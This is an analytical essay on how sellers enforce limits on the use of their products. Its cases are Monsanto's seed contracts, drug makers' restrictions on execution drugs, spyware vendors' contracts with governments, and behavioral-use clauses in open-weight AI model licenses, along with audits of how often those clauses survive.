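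Monsanto enforced the ban aggressively against soybean growers. It took tips from neighbors and seed dealers, sent investigators to farms and tested plants. In 2005 the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group critical of the company, reported that Monsanto had 75 employees and a $10 million annual budget for this work. Between 1997 and April 2010, Monsanto filed 144 lawsuits over unauthorized use of its seed and settled about 700 other cases without suing. The defendants were a tiny share of its customers, but other farmers could easily hear about a lawsuit in their county.

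A farmer who lost in court could owe far more than the price of the seed. Homan McFarling, a Mississippi farmer, saved and replanted Monsanto's soybeans in the late 1990s, when the license fee was $6.50 a bag. His agreement set damages at 120 times the fee, but an appeals court rejected that amount in 2004 as an unlawful penalty. A jury then awarded Monsanto $40 for each bag of saved seed, about six times the fee, and in 2007 the appeals court upheld the total of $375,000. McFarling also had to pay his legal costs.

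Nobody has published a reliable compliance rate for the ban on saving seed. Saving soybean seed is now rare in the United States, but it was already declining before 1996 as farmers came to prefer professionally bred and cleaned seed. Monsanto's enforcement probably sped up the decline, but the contract doesn't account for all of it.

### Bowman v. Monsanto

Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, found a source of seed that his agreement with Monsanto did not cover. For his main crop, he bought Monsanto's soybeans under the usual terms and saved none of the harvest for seed. For a riskier crop later in the season, he wanted cheaper seed, so he bought soybeans from a grain elevator, a business that stores farmers' harvests and resells them, mostly for food and feed. Most nearby farms grew Monsanto's soybeans, so he expected many of the elevator's beans to tolerate the company's weedkiller. He planted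 them, sprayed the field to kill the plants that didn't tolerate it, and saved seed from the survivors to plant in later years. He told Monsanto what he was doing.

Monsanto sued Bowman for patent infringement in 2007. He argued that a sale ends the patent holder's rights over the item, a rule later applied to Lexmark's printer cartridges. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him, leaving him owing Monsanto $84,456. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that he could eat the beans he had bought, resell them or feed them to animals, but that buying a patented item does not give the buyer permission to make new copies of it. Bowman also argued that soybeans reproduce by themselves. Kagan dismissed this as a "blame-the-bean defense" because he had planted, sprayed and harvested them.

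Bowman had signed no contract for the beans he bought from the grain elevator, so Monsanto had to rely on its patent, which covered every new generation of plants, to sue him. But Kagan limited the ruling to the facts of the case. She left open whether the result would differ if an item copied itself outside the buyer's control, or if copying were a necessary but incidental step in using it, as it can be with computer programs.

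### Unlicensed seed in Argentina and India

In Argentina, Monsanto had no patent on its herbicide-tolerant soybeans, and the law let farmers save seed for their own use. Farmers planted the soybeans on a huge scale, and many bought saved seed from other growers in unmarked white bags, although this trade was illegal. Monsanto stopped selling soybean seed in Argentina in 2004. It then sued European importers of Argentine soybean meal under its European patent. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2010 that the patent did not cover leftover DNA in the meal, because the gene no longer did anything in the meal.

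The Argentine case suggests how much the American ban on saving seed depended on patents and Monsanto's willingness to enforce them. The comparison is imperfect because Argentine law allowed some of the farmers' seed saving.

Bt cotton was growing on thousands of hectares in Gujarat, India, in 2001, before the government had approved any Bt crop. Cheap unlicensed seed remained common after approved varieties went on sale the next year. Farmers who bought it paid no license fee and usually received no refuge seed. This trade may partly explain why refuges were so scarce, though many farmers who bought legal seed did not plant them either.

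### Enforcement of the two duties

American growers accepted both duties when they bought engineered seed, but companies put much more effort into enforcing the ban on replanting.

| | Ban on replanting | Refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Main beneficiary | Seed company | Other growers and future users of Bt |
| Effect of a breach on the company's sales | Loses a seed sale | Sells more Bt seed |
| Usual penalty | Settlement or damages | Warning, then possible loss of seed access |
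| Recorded enforcement | 144 lawsuits and about 700 settlements by Monsanto, 1997 to April 2010 | Three growers denied seed after 541 significant violations, 2003–2007 |

The difference makes commercial sense because a grower with 1,000 acres who skips a 20 percent refuge buys Bt seed for all 1,000 acres instead of 800. The company therefore sells that grower a quarter more of its most expensive product. Cutting off the grower would send the business to a competitor. Seed companies want Bt to stay effective, but each gets only part of the benefit from slowing resistance, and its patents will eventually expire.

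The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and the refuge figures come from several companies. Losing access to Bt seed could also cost a large farm more than a modest settlement. But companies could find likely refuge violators fairly cheaply by checking their own sales records for customers who had bought plenty of Bt seed and little or no ordinary seed. The EPA did not require them to use those records to choose farms for inspection until 2010, 14 years after Bt corn went on sale.

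## Execution drugs and spyware sold with limits on use

Seed companies can sue a farmer or refuse to supply the next season's seed. Sellers have less power over a government, which can change the law, keep its purchases secret and often claim immunity from lawsuits. Its legal loss L in the deterrence model is therefore small. Spyware companies, and drug makers that objected to executions, have tried to stop governments from using their products in ways the sellers had forbidden.

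### How drug makers restricted supply

Until 2010, American states usually began a lethal injection with the anesthetic sodium thiopental. Hospira, its only US maker, left the market in early 2011. It had planned to produce the drug in Italy, but Pharmaceutical Processing World reports that the company could not promise Italian authorities that none would be used in executions. States switched to pentobarbital, a sedative that doctors use to treat epilepsy. The Danish company Lundbeck was the only US-licensed maker of the injectable form.

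Lundbeck first asked states to stop using its drug in executions. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Sole Provider of New Drug for U.S. Executions Faces Ethical Dilemma*, the company wrote to prisons in 11 states and none replied. In July 2011 Lundbeck (2011) announced that it would ship the drug only through a program that excluded prisons in states carrying out executions. The Center for Public Integrity's *Lethal injection drug access could put executions on hold* reports that a single distributor, Cardinal Health, handled the shipments, and that every medical facility receiving the drug had to promise in writing not to use it for executions or resell it for that purpose. The American company Akorn made a similar promise when it bought Lundbeck's rights to the drug that December.

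The contracts bound distributors and hospitals, not prisons. These businesses had little wish to supply executions and needed to keep getting the drug for patients. Lundbeck could therefore limit a determined user's access through businesses that were willing to comply. Lundbeck offered no guarantee that this would work, because it had never sold to prisons directly, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Company Restricts Access to Drug Used in U.S. Executions*. Some states had also stocked up before the program began.

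Pfizer adopted similar controls in May 2016, the year after it bought Hospira. It limited sales of seven products to selected buyers and said it would monitor compliance (Pfizer, 2016). According to the Anchorage Daily News' *Pfizer blocks the use of its drugs in executions* (2016), more than 20 companies had already imposed restrictions, and Pfizer's decision closed the last open-market source of execution drugs. Dyer (2016), in *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions*, reports that all 25 makers with federal approval to sell potential execution drugs now opposed their use in executions.

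### What the states did next

Several states sought execution drugs from foreign suppliers. Federal records published by the ACLU of Northern California include a November 2010 invoice for thiopental from Dream Pharma, a small London wholesaler. Britain restricted exports of the drug that month, and the European Union followed in 2011. In 2013 a US appeals court ruled that federal regulators had to block imports of unapproved thiopental. In 2015 officials stopped shipments that Arizona and Texas had ordered from India.

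Compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, were a more lasting source. South Dakota used compounded pentobarbital in 2012, and Texas switched to it in 2013. These pharmacies did not need to buy Lundbeck's product, so the company's contracts did not bind them. Texas was still using pentobarbital in November 2026, according to *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026).

Other states changed drugs. Florida introduced the sedative midazolam in 2013. The next year Ohio, Oklahoma and Arizona used it in executions that went badly, one of which lasted almost two hours. But in 2015 the Supreme Court allowed Oklahoma to keep using midazolam.

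Missouri planned to execute a man with propofol, a common anesthetic. A distributor had sent the state some of the drug in breach of its contract with the maker, Fresenius Kabi, and pleaded with the state to return it. In October 2013 the governor called off the execution because European export controls on propofol could have left American hospitals short of the drug. Missouri then found a compounding pharmacy and executed the man seven weeks after the original date.

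Between 2011 and 2018, thirteen states passed new secrecy laws, many of which hid the identities of drug suppliers. A manufacturer can't cut off a prison's supplier without knowing who it is, so these laws made distributors and pharmacies that supplied prisons less likely to be cut off. South Carolina, which had run out of usable drugs in 2013, passed such a law in May 2023 and obtained pentobarbital four months later.

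The replacements could be expensive. Indiana's governor disclosed in 2025 that the state had spent $1.175 million on pentobarbital over about a year, roughly half of it on doses that expired before use. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers* (2026) describes an Indiana execution that went ahead despite concerns about the drug supplier.

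Alabama avoided the need for execution drugs in January 2024 by executing a prisoner with nitrogen gas, and Louisiana did the same in 2025. Three large gas companies have refused to supply nitrogen for executions, but nitrogen makes up most of the air and has many industrial uses, so a few sellers can't control its supply as Lundbeck once controlled pentobarbital's.

### Lawsuits in Arkansas and Nevada

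Arkansas scheduled eight executions over 11 days in April 2017 because its midazolam was about to expire. McKesson, a distributor, sued over another drug in the state's protocol, a paralytic made by Pfizer. McKesson said prison officials had ordered the drug under a doctor's medical license, which implied a medical purpose, and had kept it after receiving a refund. McKesson had sold the drug in July 2016, two months after Pfizer announced its controls. Pfizer said it had not known about the sale.

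A state judge blocked the use of the drug, but the Arkansas Supreme Court lifted her order the next day. Arkansas executed four of the eight men that month. Court orders on other grounds stopped the remaining executions.

The manufacturers did better in Nevada. In July 2018, hours before a planned execution, a judge barred the state from using midazolam made by Alvogen. Nevada had bought the drug through Cardinal Health, although Alvogen had written to state officials objecting to such purchases. Alvogen had no contract with the state, so it argued that Nevada had acquired the drug in bad faith and had to return it. The judge thought that argument would probably succeed. The makers of the other two drugs joined the case, and Nevada eventually agreed to return all three drugs, after the prisoner had died.

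This argument gives a manufacturer some power over a buyer that never signed its terms, but the manufacturer has to discover the purchase in time. The argument can also fail, as it did a month after the first Nevada order, when a federal judge refused to stop a Nebraska execution in which Fresenius Kabi believed the state would use its drugs.

### Execution counts and their causes

| Year | Executions | Events that affected executions or drug supply |
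|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | Executions recover after a Supreme Court case on lethal injection |
| 2010 | 46 | Thiopental shortage; first use of pentobarbital |
| 2011 | 43 | Hospira leaves the market; Lundbeck's controls |
| 2012 | 43 | South Dakota uses compounded pentobarbital |
| 2013 | 39 | Texas uses compounded drugs; Florida uses midazolam |
| 2014 | 35 | Prolonged executions in three states |
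| 2015 | 28 | Supreme Court allows midazolam |
| 2016 | 20 | Pfizer's controls; Supreme Court rejects Florida's sentencing system |
| 2017 | 23 | Arkansas executes four men |
| 2018 | 25 | Nevada execution blocked |
| 2019 | 22 | Ohio begins postponing executions over drug supply |
| 2020 | 17 | Pandemic; federal executions resume |
| 2021 | 11 | Pandemic; federal executions pause |
| 2022 | 18 | Alabama pauses executions after failed injections |
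| 2023 | 24 | South Carolina obtains pentobarbital |
| 2024 | 25 | First nitrogen execution |
| 2025 | 47 | Florida executes 19 people |
| 2026 | About 39 by November 20 | Florida executes 20 people |

The 2026 figure is Miller and Mesa's total of 153 executions since the start of 2022 minus the 114 from 2022 through 2025. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida Conducts 20th Execution This Year* (2026) confirms Florida's count.

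Drug companies' restrictions are not the only plausible explanation for the fall from 46 executions in 2010 to 11 in 2021. Executions had already fallen by more than half from a peak of 98 in 1999 before any manufacturer restricted supply. States also halted executions for about seven months in 2007 and 2008 while the Supreme Court considered lethal injection, and a ruling on Florida's sentencing system stopped executions there from January 2016 to August 2017. The pandemic then caused further delays.

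*America is seeing an uptick in executions* (Lotz, 2026) reports that death sentences fell from more than 300 a year in the mid-1990s to fewer than 25 in 2025. This explains less of the decline in executions than one might expect, because prisoners often wait two decades or more to be executed and death rows still hold about 2,000 people. Most states that want to carry out executions therefore still have prisoners under a death sentence. However, the loss of public support that reduced death sentences may also have made governors and prosecutors less eager to set execution dates.

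Florida had found drugs that it could keep buying. It executed one person in 2024 and 19 in 2025, using the same three-drug method, after its governor decided to sign many more death warrants. A lack of drugs had not kept Florida's earlier totals low. The state accounted for 18 of the 22 additional executions nationwide in 2025.

The best evidence that supply restrictions mattered comes from states that wanted to carry out executions but couldn't. South Carolina executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024, although litigation over other methods accounted for part of the wait. It then executed seven people in under 14 months, which suggests that the drug shortage had mostly postponed executions. Some prisoners may have died or won appeals in the meantime.

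Ohio has not executed anyone since 2018. Governor Mike DeWine worried that if the state used drug companies' products in executions, the companies would stop selling it any drugs, and patients in state care would go without medicine. In the model, V was very large because the companies could withhold much more than execution drugs.

### What NSO's contracts allow

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, licenses Pegasus, spyware that extracts messages and other data from a target's phone. Its contracts limit what governments may use Pegasus for. Under the terms in its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021), a customer may target only a specific phone number connected with crime or terrorism or another legitimate intelligence purpose, and may not target law-abiding citizens. An authority independent of the user, such as a court, must approve the targeting.

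NSO had 60 customers in 40 countries in 2021. It said it had turned down more than $300 million in sales after human rights reviews and refused to sell to more than 55 countries. It also said it could not see how customers used Pegasus unless they gave it access, which their contracts required them to do during an investigation. If it found misuse, it could shut down the customer's system. This threat ought to deter misuse because customers need NSO's continuing help as phone makers fix the weaknesses that spyware exploits.

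NSO has used this power occasionally. TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* collects the company's own figures:

| Period | Customers cut off | Revenue NSO said it lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2021 | 5 disconnected after misuse investigations | More than $100 million |
| 2022 and 2023 | 6 suspended or terminated | $57 million |

NSO said in 2021 that it had also cut off five customers over human rights concerns. The sums in the table average at least $20 million per customer in the first period and $9.5 million in the second. Like a seed company that finds a missing refuge, NSO loses money when it enforces its terms. It has named none of these customers, so outsiders cannot check whether it cut off the worst offenders or how long it took. Amnesty International (2021) complained that NSO had not explained how it investigated misuse or what it counted as a "well-founded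 report". TechCrunch notes that NSO's latest report, from January 2026, no longer gives the number of customers NSO investigated, suspended or terminated.

NSO's 2021 report said that allegations of misuse over three years made up less than 0.5 percent of the instances in which customers used Pegasus. NSO later told a European Parliament committee that customers targeted roughly 12,000 to 13,000 people a year. If each target counted as one instance, 0.5 percent would be at most about 190 allegations over three years. But Pegasus is designed to stay hidden, so most victims never learn that they have something to report. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) credits the company's compliance work for a large fall in reports of misuse, but the fall could equally mean that customers had become harder to catch.

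### How misuse came to light

Outside investigators uncovered most of the publicly known cases. In August 2016 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. In 2019 WhatsApp discovered an attack on about 1,400 devices, and the Citizen Lab identified more than 100 journalists, activists and other members of civil society among the targets.

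In 2021 journalists obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had apparently selected for surveillance. Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* describes how more than 80 journalists investigated the list and documented misuse in several countries. A listed number does not prove an attack, but Amnesty's technicians examined 67 phones connected with the list and found traces of infection or attempted infection on 37. One belonged to Hatice Cengiz, the fiancée of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. NSO denied that its technology had targeted Khashoggi or the relatives named in the journalists' questions. The Wire points out that such denials are hard to reconcile with NSO's claim that it cannot see what its customers do, though NSO may have obtained customers' records during an investigation.

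In at least one case NSO acted within months. It ended its contract with Dubai in December 2020, after learning in August that someone had probably used Pegasus against the ruler's former wife and her lawyers. That was still more than four years after the attempt on Mansoor, although a different Emirati agency may have made that attempt. Saudi Arabia's access seems to have depended partly on politics. The New York Times reported in 2022 that NSO had cut the country off after Khashoggi's murder and restored service in 2019 with the Israeli government's encouragement.

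Evidence from Poland suggests that NSO may have been able to see more than it has acknowledged. Prosecutors allege that the previous government surveilled 578 people with Pegasus between 2017 and 2022. They found that the server for infecting phones "remained under the manufacturer's exclusive control" (Smalley, 2026, *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government*). Prime Minister Donald Tusk, whose family was among the targets, said in December 2026 that NSO had "full access" to the data. NSO has long denied having such a role (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Controlling the server would not prove that NSO read anyone's messages, but it would probably have given the company some way to check which phones its customers attacked.

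### Paragon's contracts with Italy

Paragon, another Israeli company, sold its Graphite spyware on the promise that customers would not target journalists or civil society. On January 31, 2025, WhatsApp announced that it had warned roughly 90 people of a Graphite attack. They included Francesco Cancellato, an Italian news editor, and Luca Casarini, the founder of a group that rescues migrants at sea. Within a week, news reports said that Paragon had cut off its Italian customers.

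An Italian parliamentary committee later found that the intelligence services had lawfully monitored Casarini, but found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. Paragon said it had offered to help determine whether anyone had used its system against him, and that it ended the contracts because Italy refused. Italian officials said they had rejected the offer on security grounds and that the two sides had ended the contracts by mutual decision.

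Paragon moved much faster than NSO had in most known cases, but it too apparently acted only after WhatsApp's public disclosure. The dispute also shows a weakness in audit rights against a state, because Paragon could end the service when Italy refused to cooperate but could not compel Italy to open its records. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes European spyware victims facing years of legal battles and getting few answers because governments invoke national security.

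### WhatsApp v. NSO

WhatsApp's terms of service also restricted use, and the company sued NSO over the 2019 attack. In December 2024 a federal judge, Phyllis Hamilton, held that NSO had violated those terms and anti-hacking laws. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. Hamilton later cut the punitive award to about $4 million, nine times the compensation.

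Hamilton's October 2025 injunction probably mattered more than the damages. It barred NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts or using technology that interacts with the service without permission. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*). Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal, which covers liability, damages and the injunction itself (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026).

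In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that the company had opened 23 new accounts and sent malicious links. Hamilton refused in October because WhatsApp had not provided clear and convincing evidence, but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the order (Rijo 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*). WhatsApp relied on one investigator's declaration and withheld the details of how he had linked the accounts to NSO.

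Those details could have helped NSO avoid detection in future. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar worry. So a company may struggle to enforce a court order even after it detects a breach, because the evidence that would persuade a judge could make the next breach harder to detect.

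### Refusing a buyer and policing a use

Drug makers could usually recognize the buyers they wanted to refuse, because executions are public and a distributor can see that an order comes from a prison. When only a few companies made a drug, they could stop most sales in advance without knowing about any particular execution. This delayed executions by anywhere from seven weeks in Missouri to years in South Carolina, and states paid more for the drugs they eventually obtained. The delays lasted only until a state found a supplier outside the manufacturers' contracts or a different execution method.

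NSO and Paragon could not prevent misuse by refusing to sell to all police and intelligence agencies, because those were their customers. The same agency might use spyware on both drug traffickers and journalists, so a seller had to learn about each target to enforce its terms. (Armed forces that use AI models pose a similar difficulty.) Cutting off a customer could stop further use of that company's spyware but could not recover messages already taken from a journalist's phone, and the agency might buy from a competitor.

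## Use restrictions in the licenses of downloadable AI models

NSO could shut down a customer's system, but the developer of an open-weight model (an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) can't shut down copies after release. The recipient has a complete working copy and needs nothing more from the developer, so V in the deterrence model is close to zero. The recipient can also train the model further and publish the result under a new name. Many developers attach use restrictions anyway and rely on each recipient to pass them on to the next.

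### How the licenses work

Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) contain behavioral-use clauses, which forbid specific conduct, such as surveillance or harassment. BigCode, an open research project, wrote a RAIL for its code-writing model StarCoder. The license forbids 14 uses, including creating malware, spreading false information to harm others, giving medical advice meant to replace a professional's, and publishing AI-written material without disclosing its origin. People may use, change and sell the model for any other purpose without paying.

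The license also has a flow-down clause: anyone who shares the model or a modified version may choose any license for it, as long as that license includes BigCode's restrictions or similar ones that serve the same purpose. They must also give recipients a copy of BigCode's license. Sharing includes letting people use the model over the internet. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a set of questions and answers about an earlier version of the license, gives the example of a company that adapts a model to run a coding assistant. The company can sell the assistant, but its commercial terms must include the restrictions.

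Meta and Google wrote their own terms for their open-weight model families, Llama and Gemma. The table compares BigCode's license with Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covers the versions before Gemma 4.

| | StarCoder | Llama 3.2 | Gemma before version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the forbidden uses | The license itself | A separate acceptable use policy | A separate prohibited use policy |
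| What a person sharing the model must pass on | The restrictions or similar ones, and a copy of the license | A copy of the license, and a "Built with Llama" notice | The restrictions as an enforceable term, and a copy of the agreement |
| Remedies the developer reserves | Restricting use, remotely or otherwise | Ending the license, after which the user must delete the model | Restricting use, or ending the license, after which the user must delete the model |

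Meta and Google also try to bind people who get the model secondhand. Meta treats anyone who uses or distributes Llama as having accepted its agreement, and Google applies its terms to Gemma wherever the user obtained it. (Whether courts would enforce such terms is a separate question.)

The remedies are much weaker in practice than they are in the license text. BigCode acknowledges that its models have no built-in mechanism for restricting use, though a company that hosts a model can cut off a customer. Meta can tell a user to delete Llama, but it would be relying on the user's word that the model had been deleted, as Facebook did with Cambridge Analytica and its data.

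### How common the restrictions are

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of licensed models with a RAIL on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, rose from 1 percent in September 2022 to 24 percent, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. It attributes the growth to several prominent models and the projects derived from them. Image generators made up the largest group because Stable Diffusion, a popular one, had a RAIL. Many people who modify a model therefore seem to keep its license label, at least when they publish the result on the same website.

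The share of licensed models with behavioral-use clauses then fell by half. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, found almost 650,000 licensed models among the 1.7 million on the site. Of the licensed models, 12.1 percent had licenses with behavioral-use clauses and 61.5 percent had ordinary open-source licenses. The number of restricted models had nearly doubled since January 2024, to about 79,000, but the number of unrestricted models had grown faster.

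Some developers have also dropped their restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with behavioral-use clauses but put its later R1 model under the permissive MIT license. In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache license so that developers would not have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service" (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026). Stable Diffusion's developers switched to an open-source license and then back to a RAIL. McDuff and colleagues think developers are struggling with the uncertainty behavioral-use clauses create, since nobody has standardized them or tested them in court.

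### Tracing licenses from models to applications

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) at Queen's University in Canada traced what happens to license terms when programmers build models into applications. They searched GitHub for Python programs that named any of about 9,100 popular models, then analyzed the code to confirm that each program loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left about 136,000 software projects. They then used a scanner to look for licenses in each project's license and notice files.

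The researchers could compare licenses for 362,424 links between a model and an application. In 35.5 percent of them, they judged that the application's license conflicted with the model's, usually because it dropped a restriction. In most of these conflicts (109,214 of 128,568), the model had an AI-specific license, such as a RAIL, and the application had a permissive one. These cases make up about 30 percent of all the links compared. Most of the remaining conflicts involved non-commercial terms. Only 0.4 percent of applications kept the AI license category of the model they used.

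In *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset through a model to an application. In 87,639 of them, all three items had a recognizable license. Among these, applications kept the model's AI license category 4.2 percent of the time. The rate was even lower for StarCoder, as 314 of the 321 licensed applications that used it dropped the AI license label.

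The tenfold difference between 0.4 and 4.2 percent probably comes from how each study selected and counted its cases. The 2026 study covers only models whose publishers declared their training data (about 7 percent of models on Hugging Face), and it counts chains instead of links. One popular text-analysis model in the study has 21 declared training datasets, 12 of which have a license, so each licensed application that uses the model adds 12 fully labeled chains. A few models with many declared datasets can therefore shift the average.

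The studies may also have treated multiple licenses differently. The 2026 study counted an application with both the MIT license and the model's AI license as keeping the AI license. The 2025 study lists about 514,000 license entries for its 136,000 projects, so it may have counted each license separately and recorded the same application as both keeping and dropping the restriction. But by either measure, the AI license category was kept less than one time in 20.

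Survival rates are hard to interpret without a baseline, because an application can have the same type of license as its model by coincidence. The 2025 study has figures that allow a rough comparison:

| License category | Share of all licenses found on applications | Survival from model to application |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | 6.3% | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 0.9% | 6.7% |
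| AI-specific | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Permissive licenses appear to pass from models to applications almost every time, but most programmers would have chosen one whatever model they used. Copyleft licenses were four times as common among applications built on copyleft models as among applications in general. The model's license may have influenced some of those programmers, or people who like copyleft may choose copyleft models. AI-specific licenses are so rare on applications that even twice the usual rate is close to zero.

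### What a missing label shows

The audits did not examine what people did with the applications, so they cannot show how often a model was put to a forbidden use. Seven of the 321 StarCoder applications, about 2 percent, kept the label, but all 321 could have been ordinary programming tools that nobody used to write malware or harass anyone. It is also possible that the only malware generator in the group was one of the seven that kept the label.

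A developer may have complied with the flow-down clause even if the application has a permissive label. BigCode lets people choose their own license if they pass on the restrictions, and Google lets Gemma users add terms that do not conflict with its own. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that an application's own code can have a different license from the model. Their scanner would probably have found a copy of the restrictions in a license or notice file, but it could have missed a link to them in the instructions or a clause in the terms of service on a company's website.

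The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on how the researchers interpreted AI licenses, not just on what programmers did. When the researchers applied two older sets of compatibility rules, the share of conflicts fell to 1.1 and 3.2 percent. These lower figures are not better estimates, because the older rules were designed for conventional software and did not cover most AI-specific restrictions.

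Many of the applications probably don't contain a copy of the model. A program that loads a model by its Hugging Face name usually downloads it from that site when someone runs the program. The programmer has then arguably not shared the model, and the person running the program gets it from a page where the original license is available. The audits do not separate these programs from ones that include the model or offer it as an online service, for which the flow-down duty is much clearer.

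Someone who uses a finished application is unlikely to visit the model's page, and will probably never learn about the restrictions if the application doesn't mention them. This matters most for rules that a well-meaning user could break by accident. For example, StarCoder's license forbids a programmer from posting code generated by StarCoder on a public website without mentioning that a machine wrote it, and hardly anyone would guess that such a rule existed. It matters less for a rule against writing ransomware, because people already know they shouldn't do that.

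### Attribution notices disappear too

Programmers might drop a behavioral-use clause because they want to do something it forbids, or because they never thought about it. A third audit helps distinguish between these explanations because it concerns permissive licenses, which forbid no uses. These licenses require programmers to keep the license text and copyright notice, which takes a minute and almost no effort.

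*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labeled with one of three common permissive licenses. Of these, 95.8 percent lacked the license text, and only 132 models had both the text and a copyright notice. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organizations on Hugging Face, only seven had both the license text and a copyright notice.

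The researchers traced only models that came with complete licensing documents, because a programmer cannot preserve a notice that the model's publisher never supplied. They found 2,104 links from these models to applications, and the application preserved the model's copyright notice in 121 of them (5.75 percent). That is close to the 4.2 percent survival rate for AI licenses, although that rate tracks a license category rather than the wording of a notice.

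Programmers have no obvious motive for deleting a credit line, so most were probably not paying attention to the model's license or assumed it did not apply. In the same audit, 92 percent of the applications included the full text of a license, so the programmers were not careless about licenses in general. Programmers are used to putting a license file in their own projects, while Hugging Face mostly displays a model's license as a label on its page. Some of the applications may have downloaded the model from Hugging Face, in which case their programmers had no duty to copy the notice.

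The 2025 audit also suggests that inattention plays a part. For 86.4 percent of the conflicts between a model and an application, the researchers' software could suggest a license that would have resolved the problem, so most of the programmers could have kept both the model and their application and changed only the license. Whether programmers drop the use restrictions through inattention or on purpose, later users are equally unlikely to learn of them.

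### Known breaches

The best-documented forbidden use of Llama became known because the people responsible published papers about it. Research institutions linked to China's People's Liberation Army used the model to build a tool for possible military applications, according to Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that the researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues and named it ChatBIT. Their paper did not specify exactly what the chatbot was for. Analysts suggested that so little data might limit its ability to handle complex military tasks.

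Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy" (TechRadar, *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications*). Meta also said that the version the researchers used was outdated. Meta does not appear to have sued, and it had no way to disable the researchers' copy. RSIS (2025), a research institute in Singapore, notes that Meta's policy prohibits military applications but is still hard to enforce.

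Meta was letting the US military use Llama at about the same time, an exception similar to the one Crockford had given IBM from his license's ban on evil uses. Other developers' restrictions might not have covered ChatBIT. BigCode's 14 forbidden uses, for example, do not include military use as such, so an army could build a similar chatbot on StarCoder without breaking an express ban.

By 2026 the Chinese military also had good substitutes for Llama. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a US congressional report cited procurement records showing that the military sought servers able to run DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. McDuff and colleagues list Qwen among the prominent model families without behavioral-use clauses. Switching to such a model would therefore have let a military laboratory obey Meta's policy with little difficulty,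 but it would hardly have reduced the military's use of AI. This substitution resembles the cloud companies' switch to other databases, except that the military had already shown it would ignore the license.

More commonly, people have abused open image models, using Stable Diffusion and its derivatives to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The model's original license banned exploiting minors and breaking the law. Stability AI, the company behind the model, filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2. That made the new version less useful for making such images, but people could keep using version 1. Sexual images of children were already illegal in many countries, so the license probably added little deterrence.

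People also publish modified language models with some of the safeguards removed, so that they answer requests the original models would refuse. Whether this breaches a license depends on its wording. BigCode's license allows modifications and has no rule against removing safeguards. The publisher would breach it by leaving the use restrictions out of the modified model's terms, and a later user would breach it by putting the model to a prohibited use. Publishers advertise these models, which makes them easy to find, but many remain online. A website can remove a listing but not the copies people have already downloaded.

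All of these breaches left public evidence in research papers, images or model listings. Someone who runs a model privately to write fraudulent messages leaves much less, so the known cases cannot show how often people broke the terms.

### The case for behavioral-use clauses

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, made the main argument for these licenses before most of them existed. They pointed out that ethical guidelines have no legal force and that legislation lags behind technology. Developers who worried about misuse often had to choose between keeping a model private and releasing it without conditions. A license would let them release it with conditions, and could help establish norms of responsible use. Contractor and colleagues expected companies to enforce the restrictions on themselves to avoid expensive lawsuits, since company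 lawyers check license terms before anyone uses new software.

Some proposed clauses would mainly give users information. One example is a license for a weather model trained only on data from the northeastern United States, which would forbid using the model to make forecasts elsewhere. A sensible company that knew about the problem would probably comply anyway, because it would not want bad forecasts. The clause could still have an effect if the company had not known, but a clear warning in the model's documentation might work just as well, without the threat of a lawsuit.

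The argument is weaker for people who want to do harm. Contractor and colleagues, who support it, acknowledge that an independent developer would struggle to enforce a license against a large corporation. They also warn that unenforced licenses could worsen "ethics washing", in which an organization adopts ethical language for appearance's sake. They suggest that volunteers could publicly list violations and find lawyers willing to work for free. A developer could more easily cut off access, but only to models it hosts.

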